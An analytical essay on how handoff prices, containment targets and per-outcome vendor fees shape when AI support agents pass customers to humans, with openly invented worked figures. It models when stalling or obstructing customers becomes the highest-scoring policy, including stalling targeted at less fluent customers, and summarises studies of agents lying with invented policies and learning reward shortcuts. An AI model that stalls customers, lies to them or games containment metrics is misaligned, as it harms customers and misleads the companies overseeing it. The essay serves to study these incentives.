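The router has no explicit price on a handoff, but its training labels imply one. Yarullin calls the large model the router's teacher, and a router that learns from a teacher's decisions also learns the teacher's cutoff. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results suggest that the teacher's cutoff could vary widely by model, since the cutoffs of the models they tested ranged from 53% to above 100%. The reported 97.4% accuracy on the handoff decision doesn't show that the cutoff was right, because a router could agree just as closely with labels that carry the wrong price.

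The router's training loss adds another assumption by weighting missed and unnecessary handoffs equally. In the provider's mixed disputes, failing to hand off a hard dispute wastes $7.50, and handing off an easy one wastes $4.50. The thresholds can correct for this, and Yarullin reports that adjusting them reduced missed handoffs. The businesses' own rules also set handoff prices. A rule that sends every question about a specific order to a person in effect makes those handoffs free, even when Fin could have answered in a few seconds.

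The provider could make the handoff price explicit by labelling past conversations with their outcomes instead of a model's decisions. One classifier would estimate the agent's chance of solving the case, another would estimate the worker's, and the software would hand off when the worker's chance is more than 0.2 higher. Both estimates need data from randomised handoffs near the cutoff. The provider would also have to refresh the labels after each upgrade of the agent, because the old labels describe what the previous version could solve.

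## How a containment target raises the price

A company that asks its support agent to contain 80% of conversations limits handoffs to at most 20%, much as Gao and colleagues limited vouchers. An agent that would otherwise hand over half its conversations has to keep some that a human should have taken. It loses the least by keeping those where the human's advantage is smallest. The target's shadow price is the extra charge per handoff that would lead the agent to make the same choices without the target.

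### From a target to a price

Suppose *p*, the agent's chance of solving a case, is spread evenly from 0.4 to 1.0 across the conversations at Priya's internet provider. Like the provider's other figures, this spread is invented. The range is 0.6 wide, so with a cutoff of *t* the agent contains a share (1 − *t*)/0.6 of all conversations. At the correct cutoff of 0.70, it contains 50%.

To contain 80%, the agent has to keep the top 0.48 of the range, which puts the cutoff at 0.52. The cutoff formula then gives the handoff price:

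0.52 = 0.90 − λ/30, so λ = $11.40.

A handoff still costs $6, and the other $5.40 is the shadow price of the target.

In every 1,000 conversations, the agent now keeps 300 that it should have handed over. It solves 61% of them on average, and a human would have solved 90%, so 87 more customers end up with an unsolved problem. These failures cost $2,610, and avoiding the 300 handoffs saves $1,800. The target therefore raises the total cost by $810, or $0.81 per conversation, and the share of all cases resolved falls from 87.5% to 78.8%.

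| Containment target | Cutoff | Implied handoff price | Waste per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | $6.00 | $0 |
| 60% | 0.64 | $7.80 | $0.09 |
| 70% | 0.58 | $9.60 | $0.36 |
| 80% | 0.52 | $11.40 | $0.81 |
| 90% | 0.46 | $13.20 | $1.44 |
| 100% | 0.40 | $15.00 | $2.25 |

Each ten points of containment adds $1.80 to the price, but the waste grows with the square of the distance from the correct cutoff. Raising the target from 50% to 60% wastes 9 cents per conversation, and raising it from 90% to 100% wastes another 81 cents. A target below 50% would have a shadow price of zero because the agent already exceeds it.

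The savings also come sooner than the losses. Spending on handoffs falls from $3,000 to $1,200 per 1,000 conversations in the first month, while the $2,610 in losses builds up over the following months. A manager who reviews the target after one quarter may see mostly the savings.

A limit on handoffs can make sense when workers are scarce, but a single target stays fixed while the delay that a handoff causes changes during the day. At the handoff costs worked out earlier, the best containment rate is 42% on a quiet morning, 67% on an ordinary afternoon and 100% at the evening peak. An agent that applies the 0.52 cutoff all day wastes $1.32 per conversation in the morning by keeping too many customers, and $1.06 at the peak by handing over too many.

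### When the cases get harder

The containment rate depends on the cases as well as on the agent. Suppose the provider improves its website, and customers with simple questions stop using the chat. The agent is as good as before at every kind of problem, but *p* now ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. The correct cutoff is still 0.70, but with that cutoff the agent now contains only 33% of conversations.

To contain 80% of the harder mix, the agent has to lower its cutoff to 0.42, which implies a handoff price of $14.40. The provider then resolves 70.8% of cases, compared with 86.7% at the correct cutoff.

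| Rule applied to the harder cases | Cutoff | Contained | Waste per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price fixed at the real cost, $6 | 0.70 | 33% | $0 |
| Price fixed at $11.40 | 0.52 | 63% | $0.81 |
| Price adjusted to keep containment at 80% | 0.42 | 80% | $1.96 |

With a price fixed at $11.40, containment would fall from 80% to 63%, and somebody would probably ask why. A controller like the one described in the previous section hides this change, because each time the provider retrains the agent on recent conversations, the controller raises the price until handoffs are back at 20%. Containment stays at 80%, and the only number that changes is λ, a training setting that few customer-service managers look at. The price rises to $14.40 without anyone at the provider deciding that avoiding a handoff is worth that much.

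The same thing can happen without a controller. If a manager tightens the agent's instructions whenever containment falls, the price rises through a series of small edits, none of which includes a dollar amount.

A better agent has the opposite effect. If an upgrade moves *p* to a range of 0.6 to 1.0, the correct cutoff contains 75% of conversations. An 80% target then implies a price of $6.60 and wastes less than two cents per conversation. So the same target can be almost harmless for one company and expensive for another. To tell which, the provider would have to convert the target into a price, which requires estimates of *p* for its own customers.

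### What counts as contained

The calculation so far assumes that the agent meets the target by lowering its cutoff. The containment rate would rise just as much if the agent solved more cases or lost more customers. In the original mix, the agent contains 500 of 1,000 conversations. Suppose it has to contain 300 more.

| How containment reaches 80% | Cases resolved | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|
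| Starting point, 50% contained | 87.5% | $6.75 |
| An upgrade lets the agent solve 90% of the 300 extra cases | 87.5% | $4.95 |
| The agent keeps the 300 cases without an upgrade | 78.8% | $7.56 |
| 300 customers give up before a handoff | 60.5% | $13.05 |

Upgrading the agent takes engineering work, such as giving it permission to cancel old plans, while losing customers takes none. The next section explains when a reward makes give-ups profitable for the agent.

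The price also depends on smaller choices in the target's definition, such as whether customer-requested handoffs count against it. Suppose that 15% of the provider's customers ask for a human, whatever the difficulty of their problem, and that the agent always complies. If the target covers every conversation, these requests use 150 of the 200 handoffs allowed per 1,000 conversations. Only 50 remain for the other 850 customers, so their cutoff drops to about 0.44 and the implied price rises to $13.94. If the target excludes requests, the price stays at $11.40. If 20% of customers ask for a human and the target covers every conversation, requests use all 200 handoffs, and the agent can hand off other customers only by refusing or discouraging some requests.

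A company also has to choose whether a conversation stops counting as contained when the agent transfers it or when a worker answers. If 10% of the 500 customers handed over leave the line before anyone answers, the first definition gives 50% containment and the second gives 55%. Under the second definition, a company can get closer to its target by letting the line grow. Microsoft's Copilot Studio uses the first definition.

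### Contracts that charge per outcome

A company that buys its agent from a vendor faces further pressure, because the contract also puts prices on the ways a conversation can end. Intercom, for example, charges $0.99 for each outcome its support agent, Fin, achieves over chat or email, with at most one outcome per conversation. Confirmed and assumed resolutions both count as outcomes. According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, which covers companies that use Fin with another firm's support software, a resolution is assumed once the customer has been silent for 24 hours after the last answer.

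Intercom deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. This safeguard has no time limit, but it covers only the same conversation. The rule as written doesn't mention a customer who phones instead, asks a bank to reverse the payment or cancels the subscription.

Since 12 March 2026, Intercom has also charged for some handoffs. A buyer can write a *Procedure*, a multi-step process for a particular kind of problem, that ends by passing the customer to a worker. If Fin completes the Procedure and hands over as instructed, the buyer pays $0.99, the same as for a resolution. Intercom charges nothing if the customer asks for a human, or if Fin hands over because it detects frustration or follows an escalation rule that the buyer has set for all conversations.

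Priya's dispute could therefore end in any of these ways:

| How the chat ends | Fee |
|---|---|
| Fin refunds the duplicate and Priya thanks it | $0.99 |
| Fin gives a wrong explanation and Priya leaves for good | $0.99 |
| Fin asks a question and Priya never replies | None |
| Fin follows a Procedure that sends unclear payments to the billing team | $0.99 |
| Priya asks for a human | None |
| Fin detects frustration and hands over | None |

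The fee can depend on where the provider puts an instruction. A provider that tells Fin to send unclear payments to the billing team pays for the handoff if the instruction is part of a Procedure, but not if it is a general escalation rule.

Intercom's help page promises that a buyer pays nothing if the customer explicitly asks for a human at any point, but the same page includes an exception. Buyers can turn on a setting that collects information from the customer. If a customer asks for a human and then stops replying without supplying that information, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

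Phone calls have their own rules and a higher fee of $1.99. A call counts as a resolution if the caller asks a question, receives at least one answer based on the buyer's content, and then hangs up, or if the call disconnects for any reason. A call that loses its signal after a useless answer therefore counts as a resolution. Intercom doesn't charge if the caller asks for a human or abandons the call while Fin is transferring it.

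#### What the fee rewards

The agent would solve the muddled dispute 20% of the time. If half of the customers it fails leave silently for good, Intercom earns $0.99 in 60% of such cases when Fin carries on, or 59 cents on average. Intercom earns nothing when Fin hands over on its own judgement. Before counting the fee, handing off would save the provider $15.

For handoffs outside a Procedure, the fee has the same structure as the reward that gives no credit for a handoff, so the vendor never earns less when the agent carries on instead of handing off. The fee gives the buyer slightly more reason to prefer a handoff, because the buyer pays Intercom $0.99 for a resolution and nothing for a handoff. If Intercom charged only for real resolutions, the fee would raise the buyer's cutoff from 0.70 to 0.72.

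Charging for a configured handoff removes this conflict. The vendor then earns a certain $0.99 by handing over and could earn no more by carrying on. The conflict remains for handoffs that a customer requests or that Fin chooses because it can't help.

A fee is income for the vendor and need not be part of the agent's reward. Billing plays no part in Yarullin's account of how Intercom trained Fin's escalation router. A fee could still influence an agent indirectly if a vendor's engineers compare versions by resolution rate and keep the higher-scoring one. If the rate includes assumed resolutions, a version can score higher because more customers give up and leave without complaining. Confirmed resolutions rose in Intercom's test of the router, which offers some reassurance on this point.

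#### The case for the fee and the case against

Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), a post by its chief technology officer, Darragh Curran, defends the pricing model. Curran argues that buyers will trust an AI agent only if its price follows its value. Intercom's revenue depends on how well Fin performs, and a buyer can compare the fee with the cost of a human. Charging for some handoffs follows from the same idea. Disputed transactions and subscription changes often need a human's approval under the buyer's policies. Fin can gather the facts and do most of the work before that point, but under the old terms Intercom earned nothing for this work. Curran reports that Fin's average resolution rate is 67% across more than 7,000 teams and has risen every month.

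The argument is strong where the outcome is clear. A vendor that charges per message earns as much from a useless answer as from a good one, whereas Intercom loses its fee whenever a dissatisfied customer says so. The argument is weaker for customers who leave without comment. Intercom's definition of a resolution includes them, so we can't tell from the 67% how many of them were satisfied. In an interview with Sequence, a billing-software company, an Intercom employee says the pricing model gave sales and research staff two shared aims, to get Fin into more conversations and to make it more effective. Both raise revenue. Customers gain from a more effective agent, but having Fin in more conversations helps them only if it solves enough of their problems.

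In Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation* (2026), CallMiner, which sells customer-service software and AI agents, argues that a contract defining success as the absence of a transfer gives the vendor a financial reason to avoid transfers, so the price "rewards the aggressive gatekeeper". The article opens with a customer trying to stop a subscription from renewing. The chatbot acknowledged that the date in its records looked wrong but repeated the same explanation until the customer demanded a transfer. CallMiner compares containment to average handle time, a measure of call length that once led call-centre workers to rush customers off the phone.

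The anecdote is weak evidence because the writer inferred the motive from the chatbot's behaviour, and a chatbot with no instructions about faulty records might have kept repeating itself under any contract. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on the story, but it applies only partly to Fin. CallMiner assumes that vendors often earn nothing when a customer abandons the conversation, while Intercom earns its fee if Fin has already given an answer. On the other hand, Fin by default hands over customers who seem frustrated, at no charge, which a vendor concerned only with this month's fees would not do.

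CallMiner would have companies pay for usage instead. The buyer then pays for every minute the agent spends without making progress, and so has a reason to make it hand over quickly. The vendor no longer has a reason to avoid a handoff, but it earns money from those same minutes, so it has a reason to delay one.

Other vendors also charge by result. Gnatta's *Intercom AI Pricing vs Alternatives*, a rival vendor's comparison, lists Zendesk and Gorgias among those that charge for each issue their AI handles successfully. The effect of this pricing depends on how each contract defines success. Some vendors are paid regardless of how individual conversations end. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, interviewed managers and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, which runs support lines for universities and colleges. Its clients pay for the engineers who train the chatbot,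 not for each resolved request. This gives the vendor no financial reason to keep a customer from a human, but it also means the vendor loses no money when the chatbot fails, at least until the client reviews the contract.

### Paying a gatekeeper

Economists studied this kind of contract for human workers long before chatbots could hold a conversation. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a *gatekeeper*, a worker who makes a first diagnosis, then either tries to solve the problem or refers the customer to a specialist. The gatekeeper's chance of success falls as problems become more complex. The model uses the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist to derive the best referral rate for a given gatekeeper. With the provider's figures and the original mix of cases, that rate would be 50%.

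The gatekeeper knows how complex each problem is and how good he or she is at solving it, but the firm knows neither. The firm sees only totals, such as the number of customers served and the share referred, and has to base pay on those. Shumsky and Pinker show that a bonus based only on the referral rate doesn't always produce the best result for the firm, which may also need a bonus based on the number of customers. The referral rate doesn't measure volume, so a gatekeeper who serves ten customers and refers five has the same rate as one who serves forty and refers twenty. Pay based only on the number of customers favours whichever action is quicker, which is often a referral.

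Shumsky and Pinker also consider gatekeepers of different ability. In the provider's terms, an agent whose *p* runs from 0.4 to 1.0 should hand over 50% of its conversations, and one whose *p* runs from 0.6 to 1.0 should hand over 25%. A 20% limit on handoffs sets a price of $11.40 for the weaker agent and $6.60 for the stronger one, so the limit distorts the weaker agent's decisions far more. Shumsky and Pinker find that the firm can get the best result from both types. It can offer two contracts, so that each type picks the one meant for it, or design one contract that leads both to the right decisions.

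A provider that runs its own AI agent can avoid much of this problem, because it can read every transcript and measure *p* with randomised handoffs. A provider that buys its agent may be in the firm's position if the vendor sees the agent's confidence scores and the provider sees only a monthly containment rate.

Dada and colleagues add that gatekeepers' pay usually stays the same throughout a shift, however long the line is. In their model, the transfer rule can change with congestion among both arriving customers and experts. Like fixed pay, a flat fee per outcome or a single containment target can't adjust to congestion.

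Research on outsourced call centres is closer to the situation of an AI vendor. *Call Center Outsourcing* models a call centre that decides how many workers to employ and how much effort to put into resolving calls. Paying for each call resolved can lead the call centre to employ the right number of workers, but the quality of service is lower than would be best for the two companies together. The provider's figures illustrate a likely reason. Suppose an improvement to the agent costs the vendor $5 for each additional case it solves. The provider would save up to $30 on each of those cases, but the vendor would earn only $0.99, so it has no reason to make the improvement. The paper proposes two other contracts that correct both decisions. Which one to use depends on whether the client can observe the call centre's effort and write it into the contract.

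What the client outsources also matters. *Outsourcing a Two‐Level Service Process* (2012) considers a client that wants to minimise the total cost of staff, waiting and gatekeepers' failed attempts. A contract can achieve that minimum if the client outsources only the gatekeepers or only the experts, but such a contract may not exist if it outsources both to one vendor. The provider already pays an outside call centre. If the same company also supplied the AI agent, there might be no contract that would lead it to hand over the right cases.

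#### A handoff price for human workers

Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2021) report in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* that some workers at one bank transferred 3.8% of calls about access to online banking, while others transferred 36.9%. In April 2018 the bank put a price on handoffs by introducing a scorecard that affected bonuses and shift assignments. Each call starts at 80 points, a transfer subtracts 20, and a call that ends in less than 85% of the average time for its type earns up to 20 more, according to the ICMI trade article *Tackling Transferred Calls Through Your Agent Scorecard*.

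A worker who transferred quickly could therefore earn 80 points, the same as a worker who solved the problem slowly. The bank wanted this because it hoped workers would transfer long problems early and keep short ones. But this part of the scorecard depended only on transfers and time, so a worker lost no points when a customer hung up with the problem unsolved. Other parts of the scorecard covered customer satisfaction.

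The median worker's transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after. The highest rates changed little. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, something else at the bank may have contributed to the drop. A lower transfer rate also does not necessarily mean that more customers had their problems solved.

Hathaway and colleagues then tested the effect of a transfer penalty in an online experiment with 273 participants. Each request took up to two attempts. The first had a 50% chance of success. If it failed, participants could either make a second attempt, which always worked but took more time, or transfer the request and start on the next one. They earned 100 points for each request they solved, and some groups also lost 10 points for each transfer.

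The researchers adjusted the length of the second attempt so that they could compare groups with and without the penalty that had the same financial reason to transfer. When transferring earned 12.5% more than continuing, participants transferred 65% of the time without a penalty and 55% with one. The researchers estimate that when the two options paid the same, the penalty lowered transfers by 14.4 percentage points beyond what the money at stake would explain. The gap shrank to two points when transferring earned about 24% more than continuing, so people overreacted mostly when the two options paid similar amounts.

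The participants were online volunteers and there were no real customers, so the size of the effect may differ in a call centre. If the direction holds, a company that charges its workers the true cost of a transfer will get fewer transfers than the cutoff formula predicts, and most of the missing ones will be cases near the cutoff. An AI agent can also depart from the formula, but for different reasons, such as the training distortions described earlier. If a provider sets the same $6 price for its front-line workers and its AI agent, they could therefore hand over different cases.

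## When keeping the customer from a human becomes the best policy

Suppose Priya doesn't believe the explanation about the temporary hold and asks to talk to a person. If the company treats such requests as binding, its software passes her to a worker and the agent has nothing to decide. Otherwise the agent can comply, or it can ask for her account number again, repeat the explanation, or tell her that a colleague would give the same answer. Some customers will close the window after replies like these. Whether the agent learns to send such replies depends largely on how its reward scores customers who leave.

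*Obstruction* is agent behaviour that scores well because it keeps customers from reaching a human they want and would benefit from. An agent that holds on to a dispute for too long when the customer never wanted a human is making a serious mistake, but it isn't obstructing. Nor is an agent that declines a transfer that couldn't help. *XYEval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents respond to misguided requests, includes a simulated airline customer who wants compensation for a flight that has already landed. The agent knows that policy forbids it, yet transfers him as soon as he demands a supervisor, who would have to refuse under the same policy. Still, an agent's prediction that a human couldn't help is weak evidence, because the agent that misinformed Priya would probably also have predicted that a colleague would agree with it.

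A single honest offer of help is not obstruction either. The agent might tell Priya that it can see the duplicate payment and refund it now, or she can wait about six minutes for a colleague. If she refuses the refund offer, the agent hands her over immediately. Many customers might accept. *Is Your Self-Service Strategy Reducing Costs or Trapping Valuable Customers* (Carter, 2026) quotes a survey by the software company Verint in which 61% of customers preferred human agents, but 69% of those said they would switch to automated support if it fully resolved their issue.

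An honest offer and a stalling reply can look alike in a transcript, but they raise the reward in different ways. Suppose the offer costs 50 cents and the agent would solve 90% of the cases in which the customer accepts. With the provider's invented figures, an accepted offer is worth $27 on average (90% of $30) and a handoff is worth $21 ($27 less the $6 price), so making the offer increases the expected reward if more than one customer in 12 accepts. That gain comes from solved problems, so it would remain if the reward scored every customer who leaves as a failure, while stalling would no longer raise the reward at ordinary handoff prices.

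### The condition for stalling

The calculation is easiest in dollars, with $0 for an unresolved case and $30 for a solved one. This is the earlier reward scale multiplied by 30. Complying with a request for a human is worth

*V* = *qL* − λ.

If the agent stalls, a share *a* of the customers give up, and the reward scores each of them *r*. The agent eventually hands over the rest, but the delay costs an extra *d*, so each of those is worth *V* − *d*. Stalling is therefore worth *ar* + (1 − *a*)(*V* − *d*) on average. This is more than *V* when

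*a*(*r* − *V*) > (1 − *a*)*d*.

The left side is the agent's gain from customers who leave, and the right side is its loss on customers who stay. Let *d* be $2, the cost of four more turns at the provider's 50 cents each.

If the reward correctly counts a give-up as a failure, *r* is zero. The left side is then positive only if *V* is negative, which requires λ to exceed *qL*, or $27. Below that price, an agent can't gain by stalling, no matter how many customers give up.

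If the company counts customers who give up as resolved, for instance because it assumes that silent customers are satisfied, *r* is $30. At a handoff price of $6, each customer who leaves earns the agent $9 more than a handoff would, and each one who stays costs it $2. Stalling therefore earns more than handing off once 18% of customers give up. At $11.40, the price that an 80% containment target produced earlier, each customer who leaves earns the agent $14.40 more than a handoff would, and the threshold falls to 12%.

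Most companies fall between these extremes, because some customers who give up come back, complain or leave a bad rating. If the company catches a fraction *s* of give-ups and scores them zero, the average give-up earns $30 × (1 − *s*). Stalling never pays once this is no higher than *V*, which happens when *s* reaches

1 − *q* + λ/*L*.

That is 30% at a price of $6 and 48% at $11.40.

| Handoff price λ | Value of complying | Give-ups needed for stalling to pay, if scored as failures | Give-ups needed, if booked as resolved | Share of give-ups to catch so that stalling never pays |
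|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $27.00 | Never pays | 40% | 10% |
| $6.00 | $21.00 | Never pays | 18% | 30% |
| $11.40 | $15.60 | Never pays | 12% | 48% |
| $15.00 | $12.00 | Never pays | 10% | 60% |
| $30.00 | −$3.00 | 40% | 6% | Catching all is not enough |

How the company scores customers who give up matters more than the price of a handoff. If it scores them accurately, the agent has no reason to stall at any price the provider is likely to set, including the $15 implied by full containment in the original mix of cases. If it counts them as resolved, stalling beats even a free handoff when more than 40% of customers leave, because the human fails one time in ten and a customer who goes silent never appears to have a problem. The price mainly determines how much inaccurate scoring the company can tolerate.

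The exception is a strict limit on handoffs that also counts customers' requests. Suppose 15% of customers ask for a human and the company allows handoffs in only 10% of conversations. The agent can't stay within the limit without refusing some requests. A controller that raises the price until the limit holds will therefore raise it past $27, even with accurate scoring. If a quarter of customers leave each time the agent stalls, the price has to reach about $33 before stalling becomes the best policy.

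#### What the company loses

Even when stalling and complying earn the agent the same reward, stalling costs the company more. With a $6 handoff price and give-ups booked as resolved, complying costs the company $9 per case, as calculated earlier. If the agent stalls and about 18% of customers leave, those customers cost $30 each and the others cost $11 each, an average of about $14.45. Stalling therefore costs the company about $5.45 more per request, and the reward misses this difference because it gives false credit for customers who left with their problem unsolved.

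The loss grows because the agent faces the same choice when a customer asks again. If the same share leaves after each stalling reply, never handing over is worth *r* − (1 − *a*)*d*/*a*. This exceeds *V* under exactly the condition derived above, so an agent that gains by stalling once gains more by never handing over. With 25% leaving each time, handing over at the first request is worth $21, stalling once is worth $21.75 and stalling indefinitely is worth $24.

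Real customers who persist are probably more determined than the ones who left, so the share that gives up should fall with each refusal. Suppose 30% give up after the first stalling reply, 20% of those remaining after the second, 15% after the third, and a smaller share after that. If a handoff is priced at $6, the agent scores best by stalling twice and complying with the third request, because 15% is below its 18% threshold. Only 56% of the customers who asked for a human reach one. The agent earns $1.44 more per request than by complying at once, while the company's cost rises from $9 to $20.76. At a price of $11.40, the agent stalls a third time, and 48% get through.

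These results also depend on the reward penalizing delay. If the developers score only how a conversation ends, *d* is zero in the reward, and so is the right side of the condition. Stalling then increases the expected reward whenever a give-up scores higher than a handoff, even if only one customer in a hundred leaves.

### When the company gains from customers who give up

In these examples, the reward mismeasures the company's interest. The provider loses $30 when Priya gives up, so anyone there who saw the full accounts would want to correct the reward. The problem is different when the reward measures the company's interest accurately and the company profits from customers who give up.

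Priya is owed $42. The provider's figures leave this refund out because returning a customer's own money is not a cost of support. But a company that looks only at its profit might count it. A handoff that ends in a refund would then cost $42 more, and complying would be worth $21 − 0.9 × $42, or −$16.80. A give-up would still be worth $0, which already includes its $30 failure cost. Stalling would therefore pay once 11% of customers leave, even though every give-up is correctly recorded as unresolved. By the same calculation, such a company can gain from stalling over any overcharge above about $23.

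Economists have modelled companies in this position. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) studies a customer-service department with more than one level. Workers at the first level can offer only limited compensation. To get more, a customer has to escalate the claim, for example to a manager, which takes time and effort that the researchers call a *hassle cost*. Customers with less serious complaints don't find this worthwhile, and neither do some people with false claims. The main result is that a company can make more profit with several levels than with one.

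The result holds only if compensation is expensive enough that the company gains when customers don't pursue it, the first level lacks the authority to pay in full, escalating is a burden to the customer, and the company loses little by annoying people. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an article for general readers about the same research, argues that companies with few competitors may find it worthwhile to alienate angry customers. Companies that depend on customers staying for years use fewer levels and offer more compensation, according to a University of Minnesota press release, but probably charge higher prices to make up for it.

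The model describes a milder practice than never handing the customer over. The abstract of an earlier talk, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), describes a structure that keeps payouts as low as possible "subject to honoring legitimate complaints". A customer willing to go through the extra steps can still reach someone with the authority to pay, whereas an agent that scores best by stalling indefinitely never lets the customer through.

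The evidence for the model is suggestive. Starting in 2015, the researchers studied incentives in customer-service departments at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, and interviewed call-centre managers. Most departments had at least two levels of workers. At one Indian call centre that served a seller of language courses, first-level workers could not offer refunds, and they told customers who insisted on one to phone the head office in the United States during business hours. This shows that such arrangements exist, but not how many customers gave up or how much money the companies kept. Companies also have ordinary reasons to use several levels. Experienced specialists cost more than first-level workers, and the extra steps can deter fraud.

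Stalling customers costs a company less with an AI agent. At the provider's 50 cents a minute, a first-level worker who spends ten minutes wearing down a customer costs $5, while an AI agent can do it for the price of a little computing. The agent can also treat each customer differently. The 2019 article cites studies and surveys suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs, and infers that these groups receive lower refunds on average. A trained agent could produce the same result without any instruction to discriminate. Suppose that 10% of customers who write fluent English give up when stalled, but 30% of those who struggle with the language do. If the company books give-ups as resolved and sets a $6 price, the threshold is 18%, which lies between the two groups' rates. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to comply with the fluent customers and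 stall the others.

Reputation can restrain a company that gains when customers give up. In Priya's dispute, complying becomes more profitable once a give-up costs the provider about $49 instead of $30. Under the earlier breakdown of that cost, this happens if nearly 10% of the customers who give up later cancel a subscription worth $400, up from 5%. A provider with several competitors might well face that rate, but the only cable company in town might not. Reputation is a much weaker restraint when the reward mismeasures the company's interest, because the cancellations come months later and nothing connects them to conversations the company recorded as resolved.

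### Has any support agent learned to obstruct?

The experiments and cases below show agents that lie to customers when a prompt gives them a reason to, training that changes how often agents hand over to a human, and customers who can't get past a bot because of how a company set it up. None of them shows a support agent learning from its reward to obstruct customers.

#### Agents with an incentive in their instructions

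*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests whether support agents deny customers what they are owed. Its 112 cases cover eight areas, such as airline refunds, security deposits and subscription cancellations. The customer is entitled to the remedy in 64 cases, and a refusal is correct in the other 48. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. It then talks to a simulated customer, with private instructions that give it a business reason to prefer the cheaper outcome but don't tell it to lie. The researchers count a lie only if the model answered the neutral question correctly, which rules out ignorance.

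Across 18 models, agents lied in an average of 24% to 25% of the conversations in which the customer was owed something. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. An explicit instruction to deny the claim with a false explanation raised the average to about 69%. In every area except debt collection, 82% to 96% of the lies (with and without that instruction) involved an invented policy.

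These agents withheld money rather than access to a human, but an invented policy can do both, because a customer who believes that the rules forbid a refund has little reason to ask for a supervisor. Among the 11 models that lied most, a lie succeeded 18% of the time when the simulated customer started with low trust in the agent and 58% of the time when trust was high. If real customers behave similarly, those who trust the company most would be the most likely to give up. However, the simulated customer follows rules that the researchers designed, so the percentages don't transfer directly to people.

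Whether gaming a metric hurts customers also depends on the metric. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in companies that use several AI agents together, puts support agents under pressure to meet performance targets in a scenario where customer satisfaction rises in steps with the money paid out. An agent that games this metric overpays customers, so the pressure works in their favour, whereas pressure to meet a containment target works against them.

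#### Agents whose reward covered handoffs

In *RL-ADA*, Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026) trained a small banking agent by reinforcement learning against a simulated customer who tried to mislead it. The reward added one point for the right tool and subtracted one for a wrong tool. Before training, the agent transferred some customers to a human when it should have opened a charge dispute or moved money. Afterwards it chose the right tool in all 12 test scenarios, up from 75%.

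This shows that a reward can quickly remove an agent's habit of handing customers to a human. The researchers had marked those handoffs as errors, though, so the agent learned what they intended. The test doesn't show what the agent would do if a customer insisted on a person. With better routing, the share of scenarios that met all the strict criteria doubled to 50%, but the agent still failed a third of all scenarios outright, now because of problems with procedure and conversation quality.

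The referral-programme agent that Stoianov and colleagues trained is a closer test because it served real customers after training under a reward that seldom gave credit for a handoff. Even a handoff the customer had asked for could earn less than usual if another attempt at the same conversation produced a higher-scoring text answer. The reward also penalised the agent when a judge model found that it had ignored a request for an operator. A severe miss removed the credit for covering the right facts and cut the rest by 9%, but a text answer that ignored the request could still earn up to about 0.46 out of a maximum of 1.

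In the live test, customers asked for an operator in 11.7% of conversations with the new agent and 11.8% of those with the old bot. The new agent left 19.2% of conversations to human operators, so it could have honoured every request. Conversations also became shorter, from an average of 15.1 messages to 7.9, whereas stalling would tend to lengthen them. The average customer rating fell from 4.45 to 4.38, and the share of negative ratings rose from 18.8% to 20.4%, but neither change was statistically significant, and customers rated fewer than one conversation in ten.

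None of these figures directly measures whether the agent refused people who asked for an operator. More importantly, the training could hardly have taught the agent to obstruct customers by rewarding it when they gave up, because each training attempt was a single reply to a recorded conversation, with no customer there to stay or leave. The result is reassuring about this agent, but it leaves open what happens when a company trains on whole conversations and counts a customer's silence as success.

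KnownLieBench tried to train the tendency to lie to customers directly by fine-tuning a few open-weight models with several aims. Training for honesty significantly reduced lying, while training for outcomes that favoured the company did not raise it by more than chance could explain. Training for successful deception didn't make lies significantly more frequent under the business incentive, but it made lies more successful in conversations without one. The experiments were small and could have missed a modest effect, but they still count against the idea that any reward in the company's favour quickly produces an agent that deceives customers.

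Agents sometimes learn shortcuts when trained on support tasks. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated telecom repairs with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Most of the early gains came from guiding the user through the repairs, because this was the easiest way to make progress, and the agent used its own tools less than the benchmark intended. A modified method kept the agent using its tools and raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50. The shortcut resembled obstruction in that it shifted work to the customer, but it still helped fix the fault.

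#### Customers who can't get past the bot

Accounts of blocked customers are common, but few identify a cause. Carter gives a hypothetical example of a customer who asks why a company charged them twice and gets a generic reply about a pending payment. The customer rewords the question, the bot asks for the same account details, and the customer has to start again in live chat with a worker who can't see the earlier exchange. Carter calls this failure "false containment", and trade writers consider it typical.

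In Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Dismantle Service "Doom Loops"* (2024), the analyst Christopher Sladdin says that phone menus and chatbots trap only a low percentage of customers, although this adds up to a significant number of people. Others feel trapped even when they eventually get an answer. Gartner considers it more common for companies to pass customers between channels, and found that 30% of customers use three or more. Much of this predates AI agents trained on a reward. A phone menu isn't trained on a reward, so customers who can't get out of one are evidence of poor or deliberate design.

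Some companies block handoffs with explicit rules. In February 2026, Intercom announced in *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* that its agent Fin would follow such rules more reliably, continuing the conversation instead of handing it over. In the terms used here, such a rule sets an unlimited handoff price on the cases it covers. But a person at the company wrote the rule, and anyone there can read and change it.

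These rules have legitimate uses. A company may have nobody on duty at night to take a handoff. It may want the agent to answer simple questions about opening hours itself, or not to transfer people for a refund that no worker has the authority to grant. The same rules could also keep a customer with a disputed payment from ever reaching the billing team. Neither that customer nor a researcher who sees only transcripts can tell whether the agent is following a rule or a learned habit, so complaints about bots that won't transfer people can't establish that an agent learned to refuse.

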